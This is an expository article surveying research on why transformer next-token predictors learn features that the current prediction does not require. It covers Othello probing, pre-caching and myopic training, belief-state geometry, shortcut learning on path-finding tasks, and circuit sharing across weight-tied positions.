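# Why neural networks learn features that do not help the current prediction: pre-caching, circuit sharing and by-products

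## What it means for a feature to be useless to the answer

Neural networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence often hold information that the prediction does not require. A clear example comes from Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in an unbroken line between the new disc and another of the player's discs; the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on random legal games, the network's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, and the researchers could reconstruct the whole board from its internal numbers.

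Some of the discs on that board do not affect which moves are legal, so a network whose only task is to name legal moves does not need to represent them. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that their own Othello network represents them anyway, better than chance but less well than the discs that matter.

### How a transformer predicts and learns

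The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words in text, and single moves in Othello. Each place in the sequence is called a position, and the network makes one prediction at every position. In Othello, for example, it predicts the second move from the first, then the third move from the first two.

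Training compares each prediction with the token that actually came. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) writes the loss for a whole Othello game as the average over its T moves:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the move at step t and $x_{<t}$ is all the moves before it. Suppose ten moves are legal and the game continues with one of them at random. The best any predictor can do on average is to give each legal move a probability of one tenth, for a loss of 2.30. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the ten legal moves and two illegal ones has a loss of 2.48. On random games, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network learns this even spread over the legal moves.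 An optimal predictor in this setting only has to get the set of legal moves right at every turn, and no other fact about the board can lower its loss further.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights). Each slope is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on new games. The weights start out random, and everything the network learns comes from these steps.

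Inside the transformer each position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which consists of 512 numbers in the network of Li and colleagues. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

The first addition comes from attention, which fetches information from the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which works on the position's own vector. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector at position 12 is therefore used to predict token 13, and attention from position 13 onward can also draw on it.

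Rofin and colleagues use "feature" to mean a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at one layer and position, with fixed coefficients. The coefficients define a direction in the space of possible vectors. To find such a direction, researchers train a probe. They collect residual stream vectors from many games, along with the true state of, say, square C4, and fit a simple model, usually linear, that predicts the square's state from the vector. If the probe also works on games that weren't used to fit it, the vector contains the state of the square.

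Li and colleagues' linear probes, which sorted squares into black, white and empty, got more than 20% of them wrong. A more flexible two-layer probe cut the error to 1.7% in the best case. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than its colour, and that a linear probe is enough to read the board in those terms. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 99.4% of squares in an eight-layer model, or roughly two wrong squares in every five boards. Accuracy that high makes it unlikely that the network drops every disc it does not need.

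### The definition and its limits

Rofin and colleagues call a feature "NTP-useless" (NTP stands for next-token prediction) if at least one optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it. Every other feature is NTP-useful. They offer this as an informal definition, and for Othello they replace it with a test that a program can run. The program changes the colour of one disc on a board and lists the legal moves again. The disc's square is useful at that turn if the list changes, and useless otherwise. They leave empty squares out of the comparison.

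Suppose a row starts at the left edge of the board with two discs belonging to the player whose turn it is, followed by one opposing disc and two empty squares. The player may move to the nearer empty square because this traps the opposing disc against the second disc of the row. The move would still be legal if the edge disc were the other colour, so the edge disc is useless at this turn unless it matters along some other line. In the opening position, by contrast, all four discs are useful, since flipping any one of them changes what Black can play.

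The definition is about the task, so a network may still use a feature that is useless by this definition. For example, one network might work out the legal moves by scanning each row to the edge, while another might stop at the first disc that closes the trap. Both give the same perfect answers, but only the first uses the edge disc in its calculation. Rofin and colleagues hedge the word "useless" accordingly. The title of an earlier version of the work, *On the Emergence of "Useless" Features in Next Token Predictors*, puts it in quotation marks, and the later title adds "seemingly".

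Read strictly, the definition also counts too many features as useless. An optimal predictor could in principle be an enormous table listing the legal moves for every possible sequence of moves. Such a table never computes the state of any square, so every square would count as useless. The flip test avoids this problem by checking whether a square's state matters to the answer, whatever form a predictor might store it in. However, the test changes only one disc at a time. If two separate lines each make the same move legal, flipping a disc in one line leaves the move legal because of the other. The test can therefore class discs in both lines as useless, even though a predictor with no information about either line could not tell that the move is legal. Some squares classed as useless are thus needed jointly, which probably blurs the contrast between useful and useless squares more than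 it creates one.

Whether a feature is useless also depends on the position. Once the player moves in the row above, the trapped disc changes colour, and the row consists of the edge disc, three discs of the player who just moved, and one empty square. If the edge disc belongs to the opponent, whose turn it now is, the empty square is a legal move because playing there captures the three discs; otherwise, the opponent has no capture in this row. The colour of the edge disc made no difference one turn earlier, but a prediction can now depend on it.

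Rofin and colleagues built a toy task, Majority, in which a feature goes from useless to useful at a known position. Each sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens drawn from the most frequent token in the first part, or from several if they tie. The feature "most frequent token so far" is useless at the fifth token, because the sixth is random regardless of what came before. It is needed at the tenth, where the network predicts the first token of the second part. Whether a feature is useless therefore depends on the position, and in Othello on the particular game as well.

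A feature can correlate with the answer and still be useless by this definition. The number of discs on the board correlates with the next move because, when three squares are left, at most three moves are possible. A crude predictor could use this count to improve its guesses, but a predictor that already has the exact set of legal moves gains nothing from it. A half-trained network is not yet an optimal predictor, so a feature that the finished network could do without may have lowered the loss for a while during training. Correlation can also make probe results misleading. Captures recolour whole lines of discs at once, so neighbouring discs tend to have the same colour, and a probe may predict the colour of an unneeded disc from needed ones beside it.

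Even a sound probe result shows only that a network contains a feature. Whether the network uses the feature and whether an optimal predictor needs it are separate questions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes small synthetic tasks in which probes recovered a property well above chance even though it was pure noise with respect to the task. Elazar and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), removed properties from a network's vectors, measured how its behaviour changed, and concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

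The same gap between content and answer appears in much larger networks. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave models that process both images and text computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was in the picture. The number of other objects is useless to that answer. Yet a linear probe on the residual stream of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, estimated the number with an average error of 0.60, against a baseline error of 2.00. A probe given only the model's final scores for "yes" and "no" had an error of 1.78, so the count was available inside the network but hardly reached the answer. These general-purpose models also have to handle possible follow-up questions, so it is much harder than in Othello to say what they could safely leave out.

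### Why the finding is puzzling

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out that the loss at a position depends only on the prediction of the next token, so it is not obvious how a network would learn to store anything there for later use. The vector at each position has a fixed size and the network has a fixed number of layers, so one might expect training to devote both to predicting the next token. Rofin and colleagues note that earlier studies found this behavior in networks trained on certain synthetic tasks, but the Othello networks do not behave this way.

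Training adds up the losses at all positions, attention lets later positions read earlier vectors, and the network uses the same weights at every position. These three facts allow it to learn features that do not help the current prediction, and the proposed explanations differ in which of them they rely on. According to pre-caching, the network computes the colour of the edge disc now because predictions at later turns will use it through attention. According to circuit sharing, the colour is needed at other positions, and the weights that learned to compute it there also compute it here. The feature could also be a by-product, either produced in calculating the current answer or already in the vector before training.

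Li and colleagues also ran their linear probes on an untrained network with random weights. The probes misclassified 27% to 29% of the squares, whereas calling every square empty would have been wrong about 47% of the time. Some information about the moves therefore survives even a random calculation, so any claim that a network has learned a feature has to be judged against the results from a random network.

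All three explanations concern a feature's origin, not its function. To study function, researchers alter the finished network's internal vectors and observe what happens to the output. Li and colleagues did this with their Othello network. They edited the vectors so that a single disc appeared to have changed, choosing discs whose change would alter the set of legal moves, and the predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the edited board. The experiment is good evidence that the network uses its stored board. It does not show which of the many losses along a game made the network store the board, and because the chosen discs all affected the legal moves, it provides no evidence about discs that do not.

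Rofin and colleagues describe most earlier work on learned features as teleological, meaning that it explains a feature by its role in the trained network's algorithm. They instead take a developmental approach, treating the feature as the outcome of a training run and looking for the part of the gradient that produced it. This approach can explain a feature that has no function. In the Majority task, for example, a network might represent the most frequent token at the fifth position but never use it there. Deleting it at that position would then change no prediction, so looking for its function would not explain why the network learned it. The feature might have arisen because losses from the tenth token onwards shaped weights that are also used at the fifth. Showing this requires either tracing the gradient as the feature develops or blocking part of the gradient and retraining the network.

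## Pre-caching: preparing information for later tokens

In pre-caching, a network learns a feature because it reduces the losses at later positions. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the term, say the network computes such features "deliberately". They put the word in quotation marks because the features result only from the gradient.

### The off-diagonal gradient

A transformer uses one set of weights everywhere, but the argument is easier to follow if every position first gets its own copy. Let $\theta_i$ be the copy at position i and $\ell_j$ the expected loss at position j. Attention only reads backwards, so $\ell_j$ depends on the copies from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_j$ and on no later ones. Once all the copies equal a single $\theta$ again, as they do in a real transformer, the chain rule turns the gradient into a sum over pairs of positions:

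$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

A sequence of three positions has six of these terms. In three of them, i equals j, so the loss at a position acts on the computation at the same position. In the other three, the off-diagonal terms, the loss at position 2 acts on the computation at position 1, and the loss at position 3 acts on the computations at positions 1 and 2. The off-diagonal terms push the weights towards computing things at i that lower the loss at j.

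Suppose the colour of an edge disc in Othello first matters for the prediction at position 13. The diagonal term for position 12 does not train the network to store the colour there. The term linking the loss at 13 to the computation at 12 does, because the loss at 13 falls if attention can fetch the colour from the vector at 12. The update adds both terms without weighting the current prediction more heavily than later ones.

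Rofin and colleagues define pre-caching more narrowly. For a given layer and position, they count only the signal from later losses that passes back through the vector there. To isolate this signal, they compute the gradient of the later losses twice, once normally and once with that vector held constant, and take the difference. This also lets them separate direct learning from circuit sharing, which Wu and colleagues combine in their diagonal terms.

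### Myopic training and the myopia gap

Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms by treating earlier vectors as constants when computing the gradient. The network still reads those vectors through attention, so the loss at position 13 can change how the network uses the vector at position 12, but not how it produces that vector.

Two versions of this method block the gradient at different points. Attention multiplies each earlier position's vector by two weight matrices to get a key, which determines how much attention the position receives, and a value, which is the content it passes on. Wu and colleagues block the gradient before this multiplication, so a later position's loss still trains both matrices through its attention to earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues block it after the multiplication, which is somewhat stricter because a position's loss then trains the matrices only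 through that position's attention to itself.

Wu and colleagues also define a myopic network independently of how anyone trains it. The weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

Here every earlier position computes with $\tilde\theta$, and only the weights used at the position making the prediction can vary. If no other choice of those weights lowers the total loss, $\tilde\theta$ is myopic. Ordinary minimisation over the shared weights can't define myopia, because changing them also changes what earlier positions compute, which again rewards preparing information for later tokens.

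A theorem in the same work connects the training method to the definition by showing that myopic training converges to myopic weights for some step size if the loss is strongly convex, smooth and forward-biased. A strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, and has a single lowest point. A smooth loss has a slope that never changes abruptly. A forward-biased loss, roughly, depends more on the weights at the predicting position than on the same weights at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues find forward bias plausible, since earlier positions affect a prediction only through attention, whereas the predicting position also has its feed-forward network. But the loss of a real transformer is not convex, so the theorem makes the definition reasonable without guaranteeing that any actual training run ends at a myopic network.

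The myopia gap is the lowest loss that myopic weights can reach minus the lowest loss that any weights can reach. A large gap means that good predictions depend on preparing information for later tokens. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, features learned for the present prediction happen to help later ones, so the gap should be small.

The gap can be small even when a network prepares a lot. Suppose preparation takes up capacity and so makes current predictions worse by 0.20, but makes later predictions better by 0.25. The gap is then only 0.05. Wu and colleagues call the first amount the myopia bonus and the second the myopia malus, since a myopic network would gain the first and lose the second. Measuring the bonus exactly could take a separate training run for every position, so they define a local myopia bonus that is easier to estimate. They take an ordinary trained network, freeze what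 it computes at earlier positions, and ask how much the loss could fall if the weights at the predicting position were used only for the current prediction. To estimate this, they train a second network that attends to the frozen vectors of the first. If the second network predicts much better, preparation was making the first network's current predictions much worse.

### A task that requires preparation

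To show that transformers can learn to pre-cache, Wu and colleagues built a task in which the network profits from working on each input before it needs the result. Each input $x_n$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. With it comes a coin flip $z_n$, which equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

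When the coin shows 0, the answer is the current input. When it shows 1, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous inputs. The value of sin(10x) for the current input is never part of the current answer, so computing it as soon as the input arrives does not reduce the loss at that position.

Wu and colleagues describe two algorithms that these two-layer networks could use. In the pre-caching algorithm, the first layer computes the sine of the input at each position. Attention in the second layer then collects the ten stored sines, and the network adds them up. In the brute-force algorithm, the first layer does nothing useful, and the second layer fetches the ten raw inputs and must compute all ten sines at once. Even one sine takes a fair number of units to approximate, because sin(10x) completes a full wave every time x grows by about 0.63. The brute-force algorithm needs a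 single layer to compute a rapidly oscillating function of ten variables, while the pre-caching algorithm needs only functions of one variable.

Wu and colleagues trained networks on 30 million sequences of 64 inputs each, once with ordinary training and once with myopic training. The table gives the loss divided by p, which adjusts for how rarely the sines matter when p is small. For comparison, a model that always outputs zero gets 1.26.

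| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At p = 0.3 the myopic network's loss is more than 300 times that of the ordinary network, and at p = 1 the myopic network does no better than always answering zero. At p = 0.01, any given sine has about a 90% chance of never entering an answer, yet the ordinary network still learned to store it. The gradient averages over millions of sequences, so the network can learn a feature that rarely helps if storing it has little downside.

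Linear probes show that the sines appear in the order the pre-caching algorithm would produce them. The probes could not have computed the sines from x, because the correlation between x and sin(10x) is below $10^{-20}$. Before the first layer, the vector at position n correlates only with $x_n$. After the first layer, it also contains $\sin(10x_n)$, but none of the ten earlier sines. After the second layer, the earlier sines also appear, all along one direction, as they would if the network stored their sum. In the myopic network, the correlations of individual neurons suggest a crude version of the brute-force algorithm instead.

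This is good evidence that transformers pre-cache when a task makes it worthwhile, because the two networks differ only in the gradient they received. It doesn't show how common such tasks are. The size of the gap depends on the network as well as the task. A much wider second layer could presumably compute more sines at once, so it would need less preparation.

Wu and colleagues also trained networks to multiply numbers written with the lowest digit first and padded with zeros. The zeros don't change the problem, but they give the network extra positions at which to compute. Wu and colleagues found evidence that the network uses these positions for pre-caching. If so, a myopic network cannot benefit from them in the same way.

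### Why a transformer cannot always wait

Preparing information at earlier positions helps because each position has a fixed number of layers, each of a fixed width. Attention can reach every earlier token, but a position that starts from raw tokens has to fit the whole calculation into those few layers. Preparation spreads the calculation over many positions. In the sine task, ten positions compute one sine each, so the position where the sum is needed only has to add them.

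Preparing information at earlier positions lets the network do more work in parallel at each layer, but it does not allow a longer chain of steps. Attention in the fifth layer reads what earlier positions held after the fourth, so a calculation that begins at one position and ends at another still passes through no more layers than the network has. A network with many layers to spare could spread the ten sines over several of them, but a two-layer network has little room to do so.

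Another reason some circuits need preparation is that attention selects positions by comparing vectors, so it can use only information those vectors already contain. An induction head, a circuit that continues repeated sequences, needs this kind of preparation. Suppose the current token is A, and A occurred earlier, followed by B. At B's position, one attention layer has stored the fact that the preceding token was A. At the current position, a later attention layer uses that fact to find B's position and copies B as its prediction. The second step depends on the first, even though the stored fact may have been of no use at B's position.

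Rofin and colleagues point out that if a feature doesn't help the current prediction at any position, a network trained myopically can learn it only as a by-product. Such networks therefore can't learn many circuits with more than one layer of attention, and the myopic networks in their experiments failed to learn a toy task that requires one.

### Belief states: what the future depends on

The sine task fixes in advance what the network should store. For a general account of what is worth storing, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, turned to the theory of optimal prediction. They generated sequences with hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities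 is the observer's belief state, $\eta$. When a new token x arrives, the observer updates it by

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one state to another. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Two belief states can agree on the next token and still differ about what comes later. One of the machines repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two tokens are 0 and 1, the random bit must come next. If they are 1 and 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the next token is 0 with probability one half. The token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but has only a one in four chance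 of being 0 in the second.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on such sequences and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct belief state. Their most relevant test used a machine that emits two random bits followed by a third bit, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this machine can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's representations of belief states closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore distinguished between histories that called for the same next-token prediction. The match with the true distances appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers at a position.

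Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction irrelevant to the next token may matter for later ones, so a network that discarded it would predict worse later on. An earlier theorem shows that a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward and cannot look back, can make the best possible next-token predictions only if that state contains everything in the past that bears on the future. A transformer can look back and recompute its belief from the tokens, so Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis that their results support. They also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, which means that optimal prediction does not require the linear features that training produces.

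The theory applies to Othello. The board determines which moves can follow over the rest of the game, so belief states correspond to board states, and an edge disc belongs to the belief state even at turns when it does not affect the legal moves. The experiments used much smaller systems, with three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. In a board game, the full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold it only in compressed form. The results explain why a network would benefit from storing more information than it needs to predict the next token. But because Shai and colleagues did not block any part of the gradient, they could not tell whether pre-caching or circuit sharing put that information there.

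### When a shortcut absorbs the signal

Later losses reward preparation only if later predictions need it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) constructed a task in which a shortcut removes that need. The network receives the edges of a graph, a start node and a goal node. Several paths of equal length lead away from the start, and the network has to output the one that ends at the goal, node by node. A simple method is to trace the path back from the goal and then write it out in reverse. The network has to trace the path before it outputs anything, because the first step away from the start determines which path it follows.

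During training, the network predicts each token from the correct answer so far. It can therefore predict the third node by finding the second in the list of edges and following its edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The losses on later nodes could have taught the network to work out the whole path at the start, where later positions could use it. But once the shortcut predicts those nodes almost perfectly, their losses are close to zero and produce almost no gradient. The network then has to learn the entire chain of backward steps from the loss on the first step alone, and that loss doesn't fall when only some of the backward steps are right.

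Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The networks fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs with d paths their accuracy stayed near 1/d, as if they picked a path at random. When given a random first step, most of the networks followed that path to its end almost every time, as they would if they had learned the shortcut. Training on reversed paths greatly improved the results. Replacing the visible part of the answer with dummy tokens also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks could no longer fit even the training data. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), which restates the task, also attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, because a transformer can learn the solution when the objective is modified.

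Later work has narrowed the objection. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training by changing the examples slightly. One change was to name a random node on the path as the goal instead of always the last one. The shortcut is still available, but some examples now require only one or two backward steps, and the network can build up from these to the full path. Mixing paths of different lengths helps for the same reason. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because it provides no such intermediate steps, and that removing the shortcut is unnecessary. However, these changes stop working as the graphs grow, and the random-goal version succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under settings close to the original ones.

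*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) supports this diagnosis. Its models had to predict only the first step of the path, so there were no later answer tokens that a shortcut could rely on. A small transformer trained from scratch still learned to look ahead by at most three steps. Large language models fine-tuned on the task reached five. Those trained on five-step problems could then solve problems of up to eight steps, although training directly on eight-step problems never taught them to do so. A network can evidently carry out calculations that it would not discover from the final answer alone.

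The shortcut itself contributes to the failure of ordinary training. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a two-path graph with a tree that branches at every intermediate node, so that the previous node no longer determines the next. Ordinary training stayed at 50% on the two-path graph, but on the tree it began to work and improved with more data and larger networks. Training the network to predict several future tokens at once solved the two-path graph and also outperformed ordinary training on the tree in most settings. In the paper's analysis of a simplified two-layer network, this advantage comes from an additional output that reads the first layer directly, which gives that layer its own training signal without interference from the second.

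Other objectives that explicitly reward looking ahead have helped too. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model trained with an added loss on the order of future tokens reached perfect accuracy on a graph with five paths, where ordinary training failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports tentative evidence that compressing the history into belief states makes general solutions easier to find.

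Nagarajan concedes in an undated *FAQ* on the original work that the striking failure requires paths that do not branch, and expects that mixing graphs of varying complexity would fix it. The remaining concern is that a network may waste much of its training signal on a shortcut before overcoming it.

Othello seems better suited to pre-caching than these graphs. The list of moves does not include the discs' colours, so the previous move alone is not enough to determine which moves are legal. Some discs have never changed colour and others have changed many times, so the network can learn from easy cases before hard ones.

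## Circuit sharing: the same weights run at every position

A transformer can hold a feature at a position where no current or later prediction uses it. Rofin and colleagues attribute such cases to circuit sharing. A circuit is a group of weights that together compute something. Because all positions use the same weights, a circuit that training builds for position 10 also runs at position 5.

### How a feature spreads

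The Majority task is a simple example. The most frequent of ten random tokens determines the ten that follow. A single attention head can find the most frequent token by attending equally to every token so far and averaging their vectors. If a sequence begins A, B, A, C, A, the average at position 5 is three fifths A, one fifth B and one fifth C, so A is the most frequent so far. At position 10 the same head averages all ten tokens, and the network needs the result to predict the first output.

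At the start of training, the weights are random and the prediction at position 10 is poor. Reducing the loss there trains the head to attend equally to the tokens so far and to produce an output that later layers can read. Both positions use the same weights, so each update also changes what the head does at position 5. Averaging the tokens so far works the same way at both positions, so the head improves at position 5 as it improves at position 10. Eventually a probe can read the most frequent token at either position, even though this never lowered the loss at position 5.

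For a feature at layer k and position i, Rofin and colleagues define the shared part of the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}} = \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}(k,i)}$$

Here $L_j$ is the loss on the prediction at position j, and sg(k,i), for "stop gradient", means that the calculation treats the vector at layer k and position i as a constant. The gradient that remains is the circuit sharing part, which reaches the weights only by paths that avoid this vector. Direct learning and pre-caching are the parts that pass through the vector, and the three parts sum exactly to the whole gradient.

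Circuit sharing is therefore a broad remainder category. Suppose the loss at position 12 pushes the network to store a fact at position 4. This signal counts as pre-caching for the feature at position 4, but as circuit sharing for the same feature at position 7, because it changed the weights without passing through the vector at position 7. The classification also depends on the layer. If position 12 reads the fact from the first layer's output at position 4, the signal counts as circuit sharing for the second layer's output there. So even if a feature at some position came entirely from circuit sharing, the network may have learned it because of pre-caching at another position or layer.

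The network also uses the same weights on every sequence. In Othello, it can therefore learn a feature that does not help at a given turn of one game because the feature helps at the same turn of another. In the toy tasks, position alone determines whether the feature is useful, which makes the effect of sharing weights between positions easier to isolate.

### Untied training

Myopic training blocks pre-caching. To block circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues use untied training, in which one set of weights makes the predictions before a chosen position m and another set makes the predictions after it. The second set still attends to the keys and values that the first set produced, so it can use anything the first set stored.

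Pre-caching can still happen because gradients still flow back through attention. If the second set would predict better with some fact from the first part, its losses can train the first set to store that fact. But when the second set learns to compute a feature at its own positions, the first set's weights don't change, so weight sharing no longer makes the feature appear at earlier positions.

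Combining untied and myopic training blocks both routes, so the first set of weights learns only from its own predictions. Rofin and colleagues compare this network to a split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres cannot communicate. The comparison is loose, because the second set of weights can still use what the first set computed.

Untied training prevents weight sharing between the two parts, but positions within each part still share weights. A gradient that reaches position 4 through attention therefore still changes the weights used at every other position in the first part. An untied network also has about twice as many weights as a tied one, so a difference in performance could be partly due to the extra capacity.

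### The two toy tasks

Rofin and colleagues trained networks under all four combinations of ordinary or myopic training and tied or untied weights at the tenth token. Direct learning remained possible in all of them. Each network had two layers, four attention heads per layer, and vectors of 128 numbers. They trained each network for 3,000 steps of 256 sequences, or about seven and a half passes through the training set, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

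Besides Majority they used a harder task, Conditioned Majority, in which the network has to output the token that most often followed "A" in the input. Take the input A, C, B, A, C, A, B, C, B, C. The three As precede C, C and B, so all ten output tokens are C. The researchers expected the network to solve this task in two steps, much as an induction head works:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the token before it and records whether that token was A.
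2. In the second layer, the position that makes the prediction attends to the positions that follow an A and collects their tokens.

The feature of interest is the record from the first step, "the preceding token is A".

Like the most frequent token in Majority, this feature does not help predict the next token during the input phase, because the input tokens are drawn independently at random. In the example, the fifth token follows an A, but the sixth is still equally likely to be A, B or C. Neither feature can lower the loss before the tenth position, where the network predicts the first output token.

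The researchers fitted a separate linear probe to the vectors after the first layer at each position, and scored each probe by the correlation between its predictions and the feature's true values. In both tasks, the probes for the input phase scored lowest in the myopic untied networks, which had neither pre-caching nor sharing between the two phases. Allowing either one improved the scores.

Rofin and colleagues claim in the heading for this experiment that the features "do not emerge" without pre-caching and circuit sharing. In the text they say only that the myopic untied networks have the "most fragile" representation, which fits the results better. We should expect some trace of the most frequent token even without a useful training signal. Before training, an attention head with small random weights attends to earlier tokens about equally, so a rough average of them already reaches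 the vector.

The accuracies are for the first output token, with the variation that the paper reports:

| Task | Ordinary, tied | Ordinary, untied | Myopic, tied | Myopic, untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |

The Majority task provides the cleaner evidence for circuit sharing. A network can solve it at position 10 by counting the raw tokens, without having tracked the most frequent token at positions 1 to 9. Myopic training does not reward preparing anything at those earlier positions for later use, yet the probes read the most frequent token better from the myopic tied networks than from the myopic untied ones. The two kinds of network differ only in the number of weights and in whether the input and output phases share them. Tracing the gradient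 during training also supports circuit sharing. In the input phase the feature comes mostly from sharing, but this changes at the tenth token, where the prediction first depends on the feature.

Conditioned Majority depends on pre-caching. Networks with pre-caching scored 0.99 or 1.00 and networks without it scored 0.76, whether or not they had circuit sharing. A network could get part of the way to 0.76 without counting which tokens followed A. When several tokens tie, a network can't predict which one comes next, so a score of 1.00 is possible only if any of the tied tokens counts as correct. A random guess would then be right more than a third of the time. A network could do better by choosing the most frequent token in the whole input, since that token is also more likely than the others to have followed A most often.

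### Sharing spreads a feature but does not originate it

The failure on Conditioned Majority shows a limit of circuit sharing as an explanation. Sharing can cause a feature to be computed at positions where it is not useful, but only if it is useful at some other position, either for that position's own prediction or for a later one. Myopic training does not reward a feature for helping later predictions, and the myopic tied networks did not learn the two-step circuit even though they shared weights across all twenty positions.

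However, the record "the preceding token is A" has a small use for one current prediction. At position 10, it determines whether the tenth token counts as a follower of A, which can change the answer. Myopic training preserves this small signal because a position can still learn from attending to itself. In a tied network, the shared weights would then spread the feature to the first nine positions. This may be why the feature was easier to decode with probes from the myopic tied networks than from the myopic untied ones, even though both had an accuracy of 0.76. If so, weight sharing spread a weak feature but did not produce a working circuit.

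To explain a shared feature fully, one therefore has to find out why the network needs it. In Majority, the prediction at position 10 uses the most frequent token directly. In Conditioned Majority, the network needs the feature mostly because the second layer has to find the followers of A among the earlier positions. The feature may look shared at position 5 in both tasks, but it depends on preparation for later tokens only in Conditioned Majority.

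Neither task requires sharing between the phases. Rofin and colleagues point out that an untied network still receives all the signal it needs to find the best solution, and the untied networks with ordinary training solved both tasks perfectly. On Conditioned Majority, their accuracy was 1.00, against 0.99 for the tied networks. That difference is too small to mean much by itself, but probes also read the feature better from the untied networks, where pre-caching produced it during the input phase. The researchers found no clear pattern in the tied networks. They suspect that shared gradients from the output phase led those networks to a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut.

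One possible shortcut is to repeat the last token. After the first output, the rest come from the same small set, and they are all identical unless there is a tie between tokens. Copying therefore helps with nine of the ten output predictions, and only the first always requires the network to work out the answer from the input. In a tied network, all ten losses change the weights that should be recording which tokens follow an A, whereas an untied network has separate weights for this. This account is speculative, and the untied networks' extra weights could also explain their advantage. A comparison with a tied network of the same total size would help to distinguish the two explanations.

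### When the network can tell positions apart

A network can compute different things at different positions even though it uses the same weights at all of them. Networks modelled on GPT-2, like these, add a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. A layer could use this information to switch a circuit off during the input phase. Circuit sharing should therefore be weaker where a network can easily tell which positions need a feature.

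But even a network that distinguishes positions perfectly could keep computing a harmless feature at every position. An unneeded feature can raise the loss by taking up room in the vector or by disturbing other features. If it does neither, removing it would not lower the loss, so the gradient does not push the network to switch the circuit off.

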